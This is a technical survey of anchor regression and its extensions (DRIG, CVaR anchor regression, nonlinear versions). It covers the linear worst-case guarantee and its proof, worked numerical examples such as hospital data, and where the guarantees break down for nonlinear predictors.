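# Nonlinear, distributional and neural-network extensions of anchor regression and their guarantees

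## Linear anchor regression and its worst-case guarantee

Anchor regression fits a linear prediction rule to data from several sources, such as hospitals or years, so that the rule stays accurate when a new source differs from the old ones. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and proved that the quantity it minimises on the training data equals the largest expected squared error the rule can incur over a precisely defined set of changes in the data. Later work replaces the linear rule with kernels, boosted trees or neural networks. Most of these versions still minimise this quantity, but some or all of the theorem no longer holds for them, so this section presents the linear case in full and shows where its proof depends on linearity.

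Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, combined nine databases with about 400,000 patients from three continents, and trained models to predict events such as circulatory failure in hospitals outside the training data. Some relationships in such data are more stable across hospitals than others. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, and this physiological effect should hold in any hospital. Their association with death is less dependable, because it arises from doctors giving them to severely ill patients, who die more often, and its strength depends on how readily a hospital prescribes them. An ordinary least-squares fit uses both relationships because both improve accuracy in the training hospitals, so it loses accuracy in a hospital with a different prescribing policy.

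One could restrict the model to causal relationships, which hold under arbitrarily strong changes in the inputs. But this makes predictions less accurate when the new hospital resembles the old ones, because non-causal associations also help prediction there. Anchor regression is an adjustable compromise between using only causal relationships and using all associations.

### The structural equation model

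Let X be the vector of inputs, Y the outcome, and H the hidden confounders, meaning unobserved variables that influence both (how ill the patient really is, for instance). Let A be the vector of anchors: recorded variables that influence the system and that nothing in the system influences. For hospitals, A is a row of indicator variables, one per hospital. A structural equation model states how each variable arises from its causes and from noise. Here it is linear:

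(X, Y, H) = B (X, Y, H) + ε + M A

The matrix B holds the effects of the variables on one another, ε is noise with mean zero, and M holds the effects of the anchors. All variables have mean zero and finite variance. I − B must be invertible, as it always is when the system has no feedback loops, so that the equations have the single solution (I − B)⁻¹(ε + MA). Rothenhäusler and colleagues also assumed that the noise is independent of the anchors. Londschien (2026) showed in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that zero correlation is enough, so the noise may be larger in some hospitals than in others.

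M is unrestricted, so a hospital may affect the inputs through its prescribing habits, the outcome through the quality of its care, and the hidden variables through the kind of patient it admits. The assumption that A is exogenous is more demanding. If ambulances take the sickest patients to one hospital, severity influences the hospital label, so the label is not strictly an anchor.

At test time an additive shift v takes the place of the anchors' contribution MA:

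(X, Y, H) = B (X, Y, H) + ε + v

The shift v may be fixed or random, provided it is uncorrelated with the noise ε. It changes some variables directly, and those changes spread through B to the others. B and the distribution of ε do not change. A hospital where a drug works differently has a different B, so the model does not cover it.

### The anchor loss

For a coefficient vector b, write R = Y − Xᵀb for the residual and P_A R for the best linear prediction of that residual from the anchors. The anchor loss is

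E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²]

where the expectations are over the training distribution and γ ≥ 0 is the penalty strength. With discrete environments, P_A R is simply the mean residual of the environment that an observation belongs to. The loss becomes

Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ μₑ(b)²

Here wₑ is the share of the data from environment e, σₑ²(b) is the variance of the residuals within it, and μₑ(b) is their mean. If a hospital has a large mean residual, the rule systematically predicts too high or too low there, and γ sets how heavily the loss weights such errors relative to the scatter within hospitals. Some papers, including the hospital study by Londschien and colleagues, write the same loss as the ordinary squared error plus (γ − 1) times the anchor part, because the ordinary error already contains that part once.

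Three values of γ give familiar estimators. At γ = 0, the estimator uses only the variation within environments, which is equivalent to regressing the anchors out of X and Y and fitting least squares to what remains. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the estimator is least squares. As γ grows without limit, the objective penalizes any correlation between the residual and the anchors ever more heavily, and the estimator approaches two-stage least squares, the standard method of instrumental-variables regression.

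Fitting needs no special software. Let Π_A be the matrix that projects a data column onto the columns of A, and set

W = I − (1 − √γ) Π_A

Multiplying a residual vector by W leaves the part that the anchors do not explain unchanged and scales the part they explain by √γ. The squared length of the result is the sample anchor loss. One therefore centres the data, computes WY and WX, and regresses WY on WX with ordinary least squares, or with the lasso if there are many inputs. In the hospital example with γ = 7, the transformation moves each hospital's averages about 2.65 times as far from the overall average, while patients keep their positions relative to their own hospital's average. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificially perturbed data, and they warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid. Prediction does not use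 the anchors, which is convenient because test data typically come without them, as Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) point out in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*.

### The theorem and its proof

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that for every coefficient vector b,

sup E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²] = E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²]

where E_v is the expectation under the shift v and the supremum runs over all shifts with

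E[vvᵀ] ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The left side is the worst-case risk and the right side is the anchor loss. The sign ≼ between the two matrices means that, along any direction, the average squared shift is at most γ times the average squared contribution of the anchors in training. So γ = 7 covers shifts up to √7, or about 2.65, times the typical size of that contribution.

Since the equality holds for every b, the b that minimises the anchor loss also minimises the worst-case risk. The worst-case risk of any other linear rule, however it was obtained, equals its anchor loss on the training distribution. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, similarly interprets the result as expressing the risk on future unseen data as a penalised risk on the data at hand. Computing this does not require knowing B or M. However, M includes effects on hidden variables, so the analyst usually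 cannot list the shifts in the set.

The proof is short. Solving the shifted equations gives (X, Y, H) = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + v). The residual is a fixed linear combination of X and Y, hence

Y − Xᵀb = wᵀ(ε + v) = wᵀε + wᵀv

for a vector w that depends on B and b and not on v. This step uses linearity, both of the system and of the prediction rule: the shift enters the residual as a separate term, with the same weights whatever its size.

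Now square the residual and take expectations:

E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²] = E[(wᵀε)²] + 2 E[(wᵀε)(wᵀv)] + E[(wᵀv)²]

The middle cross term vanishes because ε has mean zero and is uncorrelated with v. This step also depends on linearity, because zero correlation between ε and v ensures that products of linear functions of them average to zero but doesn't ensure this for nonlinear functions.

The remaining term to maximise is E[(wᵀv)²] = wᵀ E[vvᵀ] w. By the definition of the shift set, it is at most γ wᵀ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ w = γ E[(wᵀMA)²]. The shift v = √γ M A′, with A′ a fresh draw of the anchors, attains this bound. In the training data, the residual is wᵀε + wᵀMA. The anchors explain wᵀMA and leave wᵀε, so E[(wᵀε)²] + γ E[(wᵀMA)²] is the anchor loss. Both steps that use linearity generally fail for a nonlinear predictor, even if the loss has the same form.

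### A worked example

Take one input, one anchor and one hidden confounder, with A, H and both noise terms independent and standard normal:

X = A + H + ε_X, Y = βX + H + ε_Y

Write the fitted coefficient as b = β + d. The residual is then (1 − d)H + ε_Y − dε_X − dA. Replacing A by a shift of size t gives the risk

1 + (1 − d)² + d² + t²d²

The anchor loss is the same expression with γ in place of t². Setting its derivative to zero gives d = 1/(2 + γ), so the coefficient is β + 1/(2 + γ). Londschien reports the same value for this system. The table's column for squared shift 1 shows the training risk, because A² averages 1.

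| γ | Coefficient | Risk at t² = 0 | t² = 1 (training) | t² = 7 | t² = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | β + 1/2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 5.50 |
| 1 (least squares) | β + 1/3 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 7 | β + 1/9 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| ∞ | β | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Least squares has risk 1.67 in training and 2.33 at squared shift 7, while anchor regression with γ = 7 has risk 1.81 and 1.89. The risk of anchor regression is therefore about 0.15 higher if nothing changes and about 0.44 lower at the edge of the shift set. Least squares remains the better choice for squared shifts below 2.5, and beyond 16 the true causal coefficient β has lower risk than both. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) makes explicit that least squares also has a guarantee, since it minimises the worst-case risk over shifts no larger than those in training.

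Rothenhäusler and colleagues showed that, for jointly Gaussian data, the anchor loss is a quantile of the risk given the anchor, and γ is the same quantile of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. In the example, γ = 7 is roughly the 99.2nd percentile, so β + 1/9 minimises the risk level that is exceeded at only about 0.8% of anchor values.

For real data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation that holds out whole levels of the anchor. They tried the method on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with the day as anchor. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of daily error, 10% lower than with least squares.

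### The link to instrumental variables

In the worked example, the anchor A affects the outcome only through the input and is unrelated to the hidden confounder, so it is an instrument. Economists use instruments to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounding. At the true coefficient β, the residual H + ε_Y is uncorrelated with A, and two-stage least squares solves for the coefficient with that property. This is why the last row of the table is β.

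The estimators between least squares and two-stage least squares also predate anchor regression. Econometricians have known them since the 1950s as K-class estimators, indexed by a number κ that is 0 for least squares and 1 for two-stage least squares. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, showed that they match anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − κ) when the model has no anchors among its predictors. They also proved that, for a fixed κ below 1, the estimator converges as the sample grows to the coefficient with the smallest worst-case risk over bounded interventions on the anchors. The proof does not require the data to identify the causal coefficient.

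Anchor regression departs from the older theory on that last point. Suppose the anchor in the example also acts on the outcome directly, so that Y = βX + H + A + ε_Y and the anchor is no longer a valid instrument. The anchor-regression coefficient becomes β + (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which tends to β + 1, so it is wrong as an estimate of the causal effect however large γ is. But it still protects against shifts. With coefficient β + 1, the residual is ε_Y − ε_X, which doesn't depend on the shift, so the risk is 2 at any shift strength. The causal coefficient β has risk 2 + t² under the same shifts, which makes β + 1 the better choice for prediction in a new hospital.

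### Directions and samples

The guarantee covers only shift directions that occurred in training. If the anchors never moved the system along some direction, the right side of the condition on E[vvᵀ] is zero there, however large γ is. In the modified example, the anchor always moves X and Y together by equal direct amounts, so the shift set contains only such joint movements. Suppose the new hospital shifts X alone, with squared size 7. The fit with γ = 7 then has risk 7.33, compared with 4.67 for least squares. The penalty raises the risk because it adjusts for joint movements, and that adjustment is wrong when X moves alone.

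Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, studied this limit for linear systems in which the shifts act on the inputs. Training data determine the causal coefficients only along the directions in which the inputs shifted during training, so many different systems fit the same data. The worst-case risk over these systems grows in proportion to the square of the unseen shift's size, for both anchor regression and least squares. Some other methods can slow this growth, but none can avoid it. For large unseen shifts, the best prediction rule gives no weight to the inputs along the new directions. Adding anchors covers more directions, but anchors for shifts that never happen make the predictions needlessly cautious.

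The theorem also assumes exact expectations under the training distribution, whereas with a finite sample one minimises an estimate of the anchor loss. Rothenhäusler and colleagues bounded the resulting excess in worst-case risk for discrete anchors, Gaussian noise and a lasso penalty. If all environments get equal weight and the inputs satisfy a further condition, the bound is of order s(log d + log m)/n_min, where s is the number of nonzero coefficients, d the number of inputs, m the number of environments and n_min the size of the smallest environment. A single small environment, such as a hospital with few patients, can therefore weaken the bound for the whole fit.

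Larger γ also makes the estimate noisier. In the original worked example with 100 observations, Londschien's variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.075 for the least-squares coefficient, 0.10 at γ = 7, and 0.14 in the limit of large γ.

Small environments cause a separate bias. The square of an estimated mean residual is too large by σₑ²/nₑ on average, where nₑ is the number of observations in the environment, so the method partly penalizes noise. Londschien points out that when environments are of equal size, this caps the effective penalty at nₑ, however large γ is. With ten patients per hospital, the cap is 10, and a nominal γ of 7 acts like one of about 4.4.

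## Deciding which shifts to guard against while the model stays linear

An application can fall outside the linear theorem because new environments shift in ways the original shift set describes badly, or because the best prediction rule is nonlinear. The first problem has exact solutions when the system and the rule are both linear, so it makes sense to choose the shift set before choosing a kernel or a network.

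When hospitals are the anchors, the original shift set depends only on differences between the hospitals' means, averaged over hospitals. The set therefore does not grow if one hospital's values vary more around the same mean, and averaging dilutes the shift of a small hospital that differs greatly from the rest. DRIG changes the set to include differences in variance, and CVaR anchor regression changes it to include rare, large shifts.

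### Differences in variance: DRIG

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG). In environment e, their model is

(X, Y) = B (X, Y) + εₑ

The matrix B is the same in every environment, and I − B is invertible. The vector εₑ now combines ordinary noise, the influence of hidden confounders and any disturbance the environment adds. Its components may be correlated, and its whole distribution may differ between environments. Let Sₑ = E[εₑεₑᵀ] be its matrix of second moments, which reflects both means and variances.

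DRIG also requires a reference environment, numbered 0, that is the least disturbed in every direction, meaning S₀ ≼ Sₑ for every e. In a gene-editing experiment, the untreated cells are a natural candidate. Because all environments share B, this ordering holds exactly when the second-moment matrices of the observed (X, Y) are ordered the same way, so an analyst can check it on the data.

Write Lₑ(b) for the mean squared error of coefficient vector b in environment e, and let the weights ωₑ be nonnegative and sum to one. DRIG minimises

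L₀(b) + γ Σₑ ωₑ [Lₑ(b) − L₀(b)]

This is the reference risk plus γ times the average excess risk in the other environments. At γ = 0 it gives least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 least squares on the pooled data. Shen and colleagues use the smallest environment risk in place of L₀, which is equivalent under their assumption. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) uses the version with a fixed reference.

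The objective equals the worst-case risk over all test systems (X, Y) = B (X, Y) + u with

E[uuᵀ] ≼ S₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Sₑ − S₀)

Here u replaces the entire noise vector, whereas the shift v in anchor regression replaced only the anchors' contribution, so the proof is even shorter. The residual is again a fixed linear combination wᵀεₑ, so the risk in environment e is wᵀSₑw. The objective is therefore wᵀKw, where K is the matrix on the right of the condition. The largest value that E[(wᵀu)²] can take under the condition is also wᵀKw. As Yang and colleagues point out, one can also evaluate the objective for a nonlinear rule, but its equality with this largest value is specific to linear systems and linear rules.

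Rewriting both shift sets in the same form shows how DRIG differs from anchor regression. Let mₑ be the mean of εₑ. If each environment adds an independent disturbance to common noise, then the upper limits on E[uuᵀ] are

- anchor regression: Σₑ ωₑSₑ + (γ − 1) Σₑ ωₑ mₑmₑᵀ
- DRIG: Σₑ ωₑSₑ + (γ − 1) Σₑ ωₑ (Sₑ − S₀)

Anchor regression extrapolates only the means, while DRIG extrapolates both means and variances. For γ ≥ 1, DRIG guards against every shift that anchor regression does. The two losses are identical when the environments differ only by fixed additive shifts and the reference environment has shift zero.

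Shen and colleagues give a simple example with one input X, where Y = 2X + ε_Y in both environments. The noise terms of X and Y each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The second environment adds a random shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to X. With γ = 5 and no intercept, DRIG covers shifts of X with mean square up to 3.125, and anchor regression covers them up to 1.125. At a mean square of 3.125, the risks are 0.94 for DRIG, 0.99 for anchor regression, 1.08 for pooled least squares and 1 for the causal coefficient. With no shift, they are 0.89, 0.82, 0.79 and 1, respectively.

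Comparing the methods at equal γ favors DRIG, however. Anchor regression with γ = 21 gives exactly the same coefficient here as DRIG with γ = 5, because with a single input the two sets differ only in size. In two other situations, no value of γ makes anchor regression match DRIG. If the added amount had mean zero, the anchors would explain none of the residual, and anchor regression would equal least squares for every γ. With several inputs, the sets also differ in direction. If one environment disturbs two inputs, a fixed shift gives the analyst only one direction to extrapolate, while a random disturbance generally lets DRIG extrapolate in both.

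Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on gene expression in single human cells, predicting one gene from nine others. The training data included 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. They tested the methods on interventions on other genes, keeping only the 50 environments where least squares fitted to the untreated cells did worst. DRIG had a lower worst-case error than anchor regression, and its error levelled off once γ exceeded about 5. The comparison with anchor regression is more informative than the one with least squares, because choosing environments where least squares does badly favours any robust method over it.

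Their second dataset is closer to the hospital problem. They trained on 784 intensive-care patients from four US regions to predict heart rate, and tested on 67 patients from a Boston hospital. DRIG beat pooled least squares, but anchor regression did not. However, no region met the condition for a reference environment, and the test set was small. Shen and colleagues also prove the guarantee under a weaker condition, which allows a group of mildly disturbed environments instead of a single reference, provided the fitted risks meet a further requirement. Hospitals may not meet even this condition, because none is an undisturbed version of the others.

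If inputs from the target hospital are available, they can help choose the shift set. A variant called DRIG-A picks γ and the weights ωₑ so that the extrapolated second moments match those of the target data as closely as possible. It can do this without any outcomes from the target.

### Rare, large shifts: CVaR anchor regression

Londschien keeps anchor regression's focus on means and changes the average over environments. In the notation of the anchor loss, with wₑ the share of the data, σₑ²(b) the residual variance and μₑ(b) the mean residual, CVaR anchor regression minimises

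Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μₑ(b)²)

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst α-fraction. For discrete environments, it is the largest value of Σₑ qₑ μₑ(b)² over weights qₑ that sum to one and satisfy 0 ≤ qₑ ≤ wₑ/α, where wₑ is environment e's share of the data and μₑ(b) is its mean residual. At α = 1, the weights must equal the data shares, which gives ordinary anchor regression. As α falls, the penalty can concentrate on the environments with the largest squared mean residuals.

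Let δₑ be the shift in environment e, that is, the value of MA there. Londschien proves that for every b the objective equals the worst-case risk over shifts v that satisfy

E[vvᵀ] ≼ γ Σₑ qₑ δₑδₑᵀ

for at least one allowed set of weights q. The argument is the one for ordinary anchor regression, applied once for each q. Each q yields the anchor loss with q in its penalty, and taking the largest of these gives the CVaR. The theorem also holds for continuous anchors.

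For fixed shifts, ordinary anchor regression covers an ellipsoid, and the CVaR version covers a union of ellipsoids. This union contains the ordinary set for γ and lies inside the ordinary set for γ/α. When α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, it is exactly

√γ · conv{±δₑ}

The set of shifts to guard against is the convex hull of the training shifts and their mirror images, scaled by √γ. With γ = 1, the set is the hull itself, so it includes every training shift, however rare.

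An example with two inputs and two hidden confounders shows the difference:

X = δₑ + H + ε_X, Y = H₁ + H₂ + ε_Y

In 90% of the data the shift is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and in the remaining 10% it is (0, 3) or (0, −3). The noise ε_Y has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones, and all other terms are standard normal. The average squared shift is 0.9 in the first direction and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 in the second, so ordinary anchor regression treats both directions the same. Its shift set is a disc with squared radius 0.9γ. Covering the rare shift requires 0.9γ ≥ 9, or γ ≥ 10, but the disc then also covers shifts of size 3 in the first input, where the data contain no shift larger than 1.

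CVaR anchor regression with α = 0.1 covers the rare shifts with γ = 1. Its shift set is a diamond with corners at ±(1, 0) and ±(0, 3). The population coefficients and risks follow directly from the equations:

| Method | Coefficients | Risk, common environments | Risk, rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
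| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The CVaR version has lower risk than anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of environment, because it shrinks the second coefficient while keeping most of the first. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest total risk of any training environment. Its solution here is close to least squares, because the common environments already have high risk from noise alone, and moving further from least squares would raise that risk. If all environments had the same noise level, CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 and a small enough α would coincide with group DRO.

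The advantage disappears when the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian. The tail average is then a constant c_α times the ordinary average, where c_α lies between 1 and 1/α (about 4.4 for Gaussian shifts and α = 0.1). So CVaR anchor regression with penalty γ is the same as anchor regression with penalty γc_α. As γ varies, both methods give the same set of coefficients, and ordinary anchor regression estimates them with less variance.

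How much the standard error rises as α falls depends on whether γ or the effective penalty is held fixed. In the one-input example of the previous section, with 100 observations and γ = 7, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the standard error from 0.103 to 0.129, mostly because the effective penalty rises to about 31. If γ is also lowered to 1.6, which keeps the effective penalty at 7, the standard error is 0.104. It is therefore advisable to lower γ along with α, which also improved results in the worst pickup zones in an experiment on New York taxi fares. In simulations of three non-elliptical or misspecified systems, smaller α reduced the test risk when there were at least 1,000 observations. With fewer observations, it sometimes raised the risk in one of the three systems.

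Small environments cause more trouble here than in ordinary anchor regression, because the upward bias in their squared mean residuals can put them in the tail average even if their true shifts are small. Subtracting an estimate of the bias makes the objective nonconvex. The treatment of the intercept also matters, whereas in ordinary anchor regression centring the data first gives the same fit as including a constant among both the inputs and the anchors. Suppose there are no other inputs, and the outcome is 0 in one environment, which has three quarters of the data, and 1 in the other. With α = 1/4, centring first gives the intercept 1/4. Including the constant gives 1/2 under a heavy penalty on the tail, because the fit then makes the two mean residuals equal in size.

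### What the guarantee means when noise levels differ

Zero correlation between noise and anchors is enough for the proofs, so ordinary and CVaR anchor regression both keep their exact guarantees when some hospitals are noisier than others. But the guarantees apply to a test system in which the noise has its average distribution over the training data, so they do not bound the risk in a particular hospital, even if its shift lies in the set.

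The stronger reading fails in the two-input example. The CVaR fit has a worst-case risk of 3.35 over its diamond, but its risk is 3.45 in the common environments, whose shifts lie inside the diamond. The difference of 0.1 equals the gap between the noise variance in those environments, 2, and the average noise variance, 1.9. No choice of coefficients could remove that gap, and the method is designed not to account for it.

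In real hospitals the gap can be much larger. If noise levels were equal, the largest errors would occur in the most shifted hospitals. Londschien and colleagues found that in their intensive-care data, errors varied between hospitals far more than the anchor penalty changed them, and the hospitals with the largest errors were not necessarily the most shifted. They therefore measured accuracy by how many patients from the target hospital a locally trained model would need to match it. On this scale, the anchor penalty helped most in the hospitals furthest from the training data, a pattern that ranking hospitals by error would have hidden.

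DRIG, by contrast, extrapolates the differences in variance between hospitals. If one hospital measures an input with more noise, DRIG with γ > 1 guards against hospitals where the noise is even greater, so it gives that input less weight. Anchor regression and its CVaR version include the extra noise only at its average level. DRIG is the better choice if the variance differences come from interventions that could be stronger elsewhere. If some hospitals just have patients who are harder to predict, extrapolating their variance can make the rule needlessly cautious.

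### Environment labels and causal coefficients

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, November 2026) shows that anchor regression with environment labels as anchors need not approach the causal coefficients as γ grows large. In the paper's example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, so the causal coefficients for predicting Y are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. The first environment shifts X₁ by a random amount with mean 3, and the second shifts X₂ by a random amount with mean 1. The paper calls this case non-aligned because neither environment is more disturbed than the other in every direction.

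With two environments, the environment label is a single binary anchor, so an infinite penalty imposes only one restriction, that the mean residual be the same in both environments. The causal coefficients satisfy it, but so do the other pairs on a line, and anchor regression picks the pair on that line with the smallest squared error. That pair has a nonzero coefficient on X₂ because X₂ is an effect of Y and so helps predict it.

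Suppose that X₂ responds to Y with coefficient 1, all noise terms have variance 1, and the environments are equally large. Without an intercept, as in their comparison, the limiting coefficients are 9/11 and 3/11. These are wrong as causal effects but often better for prediction. If the new environment shifts X₁ and X₂ in the proportion 3 to −1, which is the direction separating the two training means, the risk stays at 0.61 for shifts of any size, compared with 1 for the causal coefficients. If X₂ alone shifts by t, which is outside the set of shifts that anchor regression covers, the risk of the anchor fit is 0.61 + 0.074t², so the causal coefficients have lower risk once t exceeds about 2.3.

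The criticism is correct, but it does not contradict the theorem. Rothenhäusler and colleagues claimed convergence to the instrumental-variables solution only where that solution is unique, and one anchor cannot make it unique for two coefficients. They also named predictive stability as their main goal, ahead of learning causal parameters. In one of their examples, a shift acts on the hidden confounder, and the true causal coefficient predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift strength. The criticism does give analysts who want causal effects a reason to avoid anchor regression with few environments. It also matters for robust prediction, because two environments protect against mean shifts along only one direction.

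Berarducci and colleagues use more of the information in two environments by penalizing distance from the coefficients b* at which the two environments' risks have equal gradients. Equating the gradients gives one equation per input, and in the non-aligned example b* is causal. DRIG's theorem does not apply to that example because it has no reference environment. Their method avoids this problem by taking the difference between the environments' second-moment matrices for the inputs and replacing its negative eigenvalues with their absolute values. The resulting objective equals the worst-case risk of a linear rule over all distributions whose second moments stay below a bound computed from the two environments. This identity requires only finite second moments, not a structural equation model. However, the limit of the coefficients as the penalty weight grows is not always causal. In their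 example where a shift also acts on the outcome, the limit is (0.44, −0.92), while the causal coefficients are (1, 0).

They also tested on all 417 unseen environments in the single-cell data, instead of only the hardest 50. With the full training sample, ordinary least squares had lower error than their method in about 75% of them. With only 100 cells from each training environment, their method had lower error in about 77%, and its largest gains came in environments where least squares did especially badly.

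## What the guarantee loses when the predictor is nonlinear

Boosted trees and neural networks don't produce the linear residuals that the guarantees so far require. One can still train them with the anchor loss, but the loss then generally no longer equals a worst-case risk.

### The nonlinear anchor objective

Bühlmann replaced the linear prediction Xᵀb with a general function f(X) and kept the rest of the loss, including the linear projection on the anchors. With R = Y − f(X), the objective is

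E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²]

To minimise this, a nonlinear method has to apply the matrix W to the residuals while fitting, which Bühlmann did with a boosting algorithm. It can't multiply the inputs by W beforehand, as linear anchor regression does, because applying f to transformed inputs is not the same as transforming the values of f.

Bühlmann's motivating model has a nonlinear effect f₀ of the inputs on the outcome and keeps every other effect linear:

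X = M_X A + B_X H + ε_X

Y = f₀(X) + M_Y A + B_Y H + ε_Y

H = M_H A + ε_H

### Which steps of the proof fail

Let m(a) and s²(a) be the mean and variance of the residual when A = a. The expected squared error at a is m(a)² + s²(a). In the linear model with noise independent of the anchors, m is linear and s² is constant, so multiplying the anchors by √γ multiplies m(a)² by γ and leaves s² unchanged, as the anchor loss does.

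With a nonlinear f, the mean residual m(a) may be nonlinear in the anchor a. P_A R then captures only the linear part of m, and the loss gives the rest weight 1 instead of γ. Even knowing m exactly on the training data would not be enough to restore the guarantee, because m(√γ a) need not equal √γ m(a).

The shift itself can also change the variance of the errors. If f's error varies steeply in some region of the inputs, moving patients into that region makes the errors more scattered. This differs from some hospitals having noisier data, which the linear theorem allows.

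### A quadratic counterexample

Let A and ε_X be independent and standard normal, and let

X = A + ε_X, Y = X² + ε_Y

with ε_Y independent of both. Consider the prediction rule f(x) = 0.9x² + 0.2. This is the true function shrunk by 10% towards the average outcome, which is 2, and a regularized fit could easily produce something like it. Its residual is ε_Y + 0.1X² − 0.2.

The residual has mean zero, and its covariance with the anchor, 0.1 E[A(A + ε_X)²], is also zero because odd moments of a normal variable vanish. So P_A R = 0, and the anchor loss equals the variance of ε_Y plus 0.08 for every γ.

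The actual error depends strongly on A. The mean residual is 0.1(a² − 1), and the error in f adds 0.01(4a² + 2) to the residual variance:

| Anchor value | Mean residual | Squared mean | Added variance | Error beyond outcome noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.02 |

With γ = 9, the shift set includes A = 3, where the error beyond outcome noise is 1.02. If the linear theorem applied, that error would be at most 0.08. For fixed shifts of squared size up to γ, the anchor loss underestimates the worst case once γ exceeds about 1.45.

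Random shifts are worse because the linear shift set limits only the shift's mean square. That is enough when the error is quadratic in the shift, but here the error contains a⁴. A shift that is usually zero but very rarely enormous can have a small mean square and an arbitrarily large fourth moment, so the worst-case risk over the linear shift set is infinite for every γ > 0.

### Whether the minimiser is still robust

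The counterexample shows that the anchor loss no longer equals the worst-case risk for every f. An analyst mostly cares about the f that minimises the loss. In this example, that is the true function x², whose error does not depend on A.

More generally, the linear proof applies in Bühlmann's model to any candidate f₀(x) + δ(x) with linear δ. The f₀ term cancels from the residual, leaving a linear combination of noise and shift, so the anchor loss equals the worst-case risk at every γ.

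Suppose also that the anchors and all noise terms are jointly Gaussian. Any part of δ(X) that has mean zero and is uncorrelated with X is then uncorrelated with the anchors and Y − f₀(X), so it only adds to the loss. The minimiser over all functions therefore has the form f₀(x) + bᵀx. No other function has a smaller worst-case risk, because the best predictor under the largest allowed Gaussian shift also has this form.

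The conditions are narrow, however. The anchors and hidden confounders must act linearly, and the fitted class must be rich enough to contain f₀ plus a linear function. The minimiser can fail if the hidden confounder acts nonlinearly. Take A, H and ε_Y independent, with A and H standard normal, and

X = A + H, Y = X² − (H² − 1) + ε_Y

Ordinary nonlinear regression gives f(x) = 0.75x² + 0.5. Its residual is uncorrelated with A, so it minimises the anchor loss over all functions for every γ ≥ 1. Excluding outcome noise, its error is 1.5 in training and about 7.4 at A = 3, while the causal function x² has error 2 at every value of A.

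The nonlinear objective therefore has no general finite-radius guarantee. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) describes earlier causality-inspired methods as having finite-radius guarantees only in linear settings. The paper obtains such a guarantee for nonlinear models with a different method, which learns a representation of the data.

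### Constant mean residuals at γ = ∞

Bühlmann proved a result for the limit of large γ, where the penalty requires the residual to be uncorrelated with every anchor. Proposition 3 of the 2018 version (Proposition 5.1 in the journal version) covers functions f that meet this condition and whose residual also has mean zero. If the covariance matrix of A is positive definite and the mean residual is linear in A, m(a) = μ + αᵀa, then the mean residual is the same whatever value an intervention sets A to.

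The proof has two steps. First, nothing in the system influences A, so setting A = a has the same effect on the residual as conditioning on A = a. Second, if the residual is uncorrelated with A, then Cov(A)α = 0, so α = 0.

The quadratic counterexample satisfies the zero-correlation requirement but has a curved m, so the proposition does not apply to it. When m is curved, the constraint removes only its linear part. Bühlmann therefore expects good robustness when the anchors' direct effects are linear and f is not too far from linear.

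For discrete anchors, m is linear on the observed categories because it takes one value per hospital, and an intercept plus a dummy variable for every hospital but one can reproduce any such set of values. The constraint therefore makes the mean residual zero in every training hospital, however complicated f is. The mean residual also stays zero in any new mixture of these hospitals, for instance if 80% of future patients come from a hospital that supplied 10% of the training data.

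The guarantee for a nonlinear predictor is much weaker than the linear result. Rothenhäusler and colleagues showed that a linear rule satisfying the constraint has the same residual distribution under every shift in the directions the anchors span. For a nonlinear f, the proposition covers only the mean of the residuals, so their variance and the frequency of large errors may change. Londschien and colleagues call it a "very preliminary" result on constant risk, but even this overstates it, because constant risk would also require constant variance. The proposition also doesn't cover finite γ, which people use in practice.

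### Amplified dummy values

A new mixture of known hospitals does not represent an unseen hospital. The linear theory represents stronger shifts by letting dummy variables take values such as 3, which they never take in training. Bühlmann's corollary for discrete anchors allows interventions that set A to any value, which he explains includes multiplying a dummy variable.

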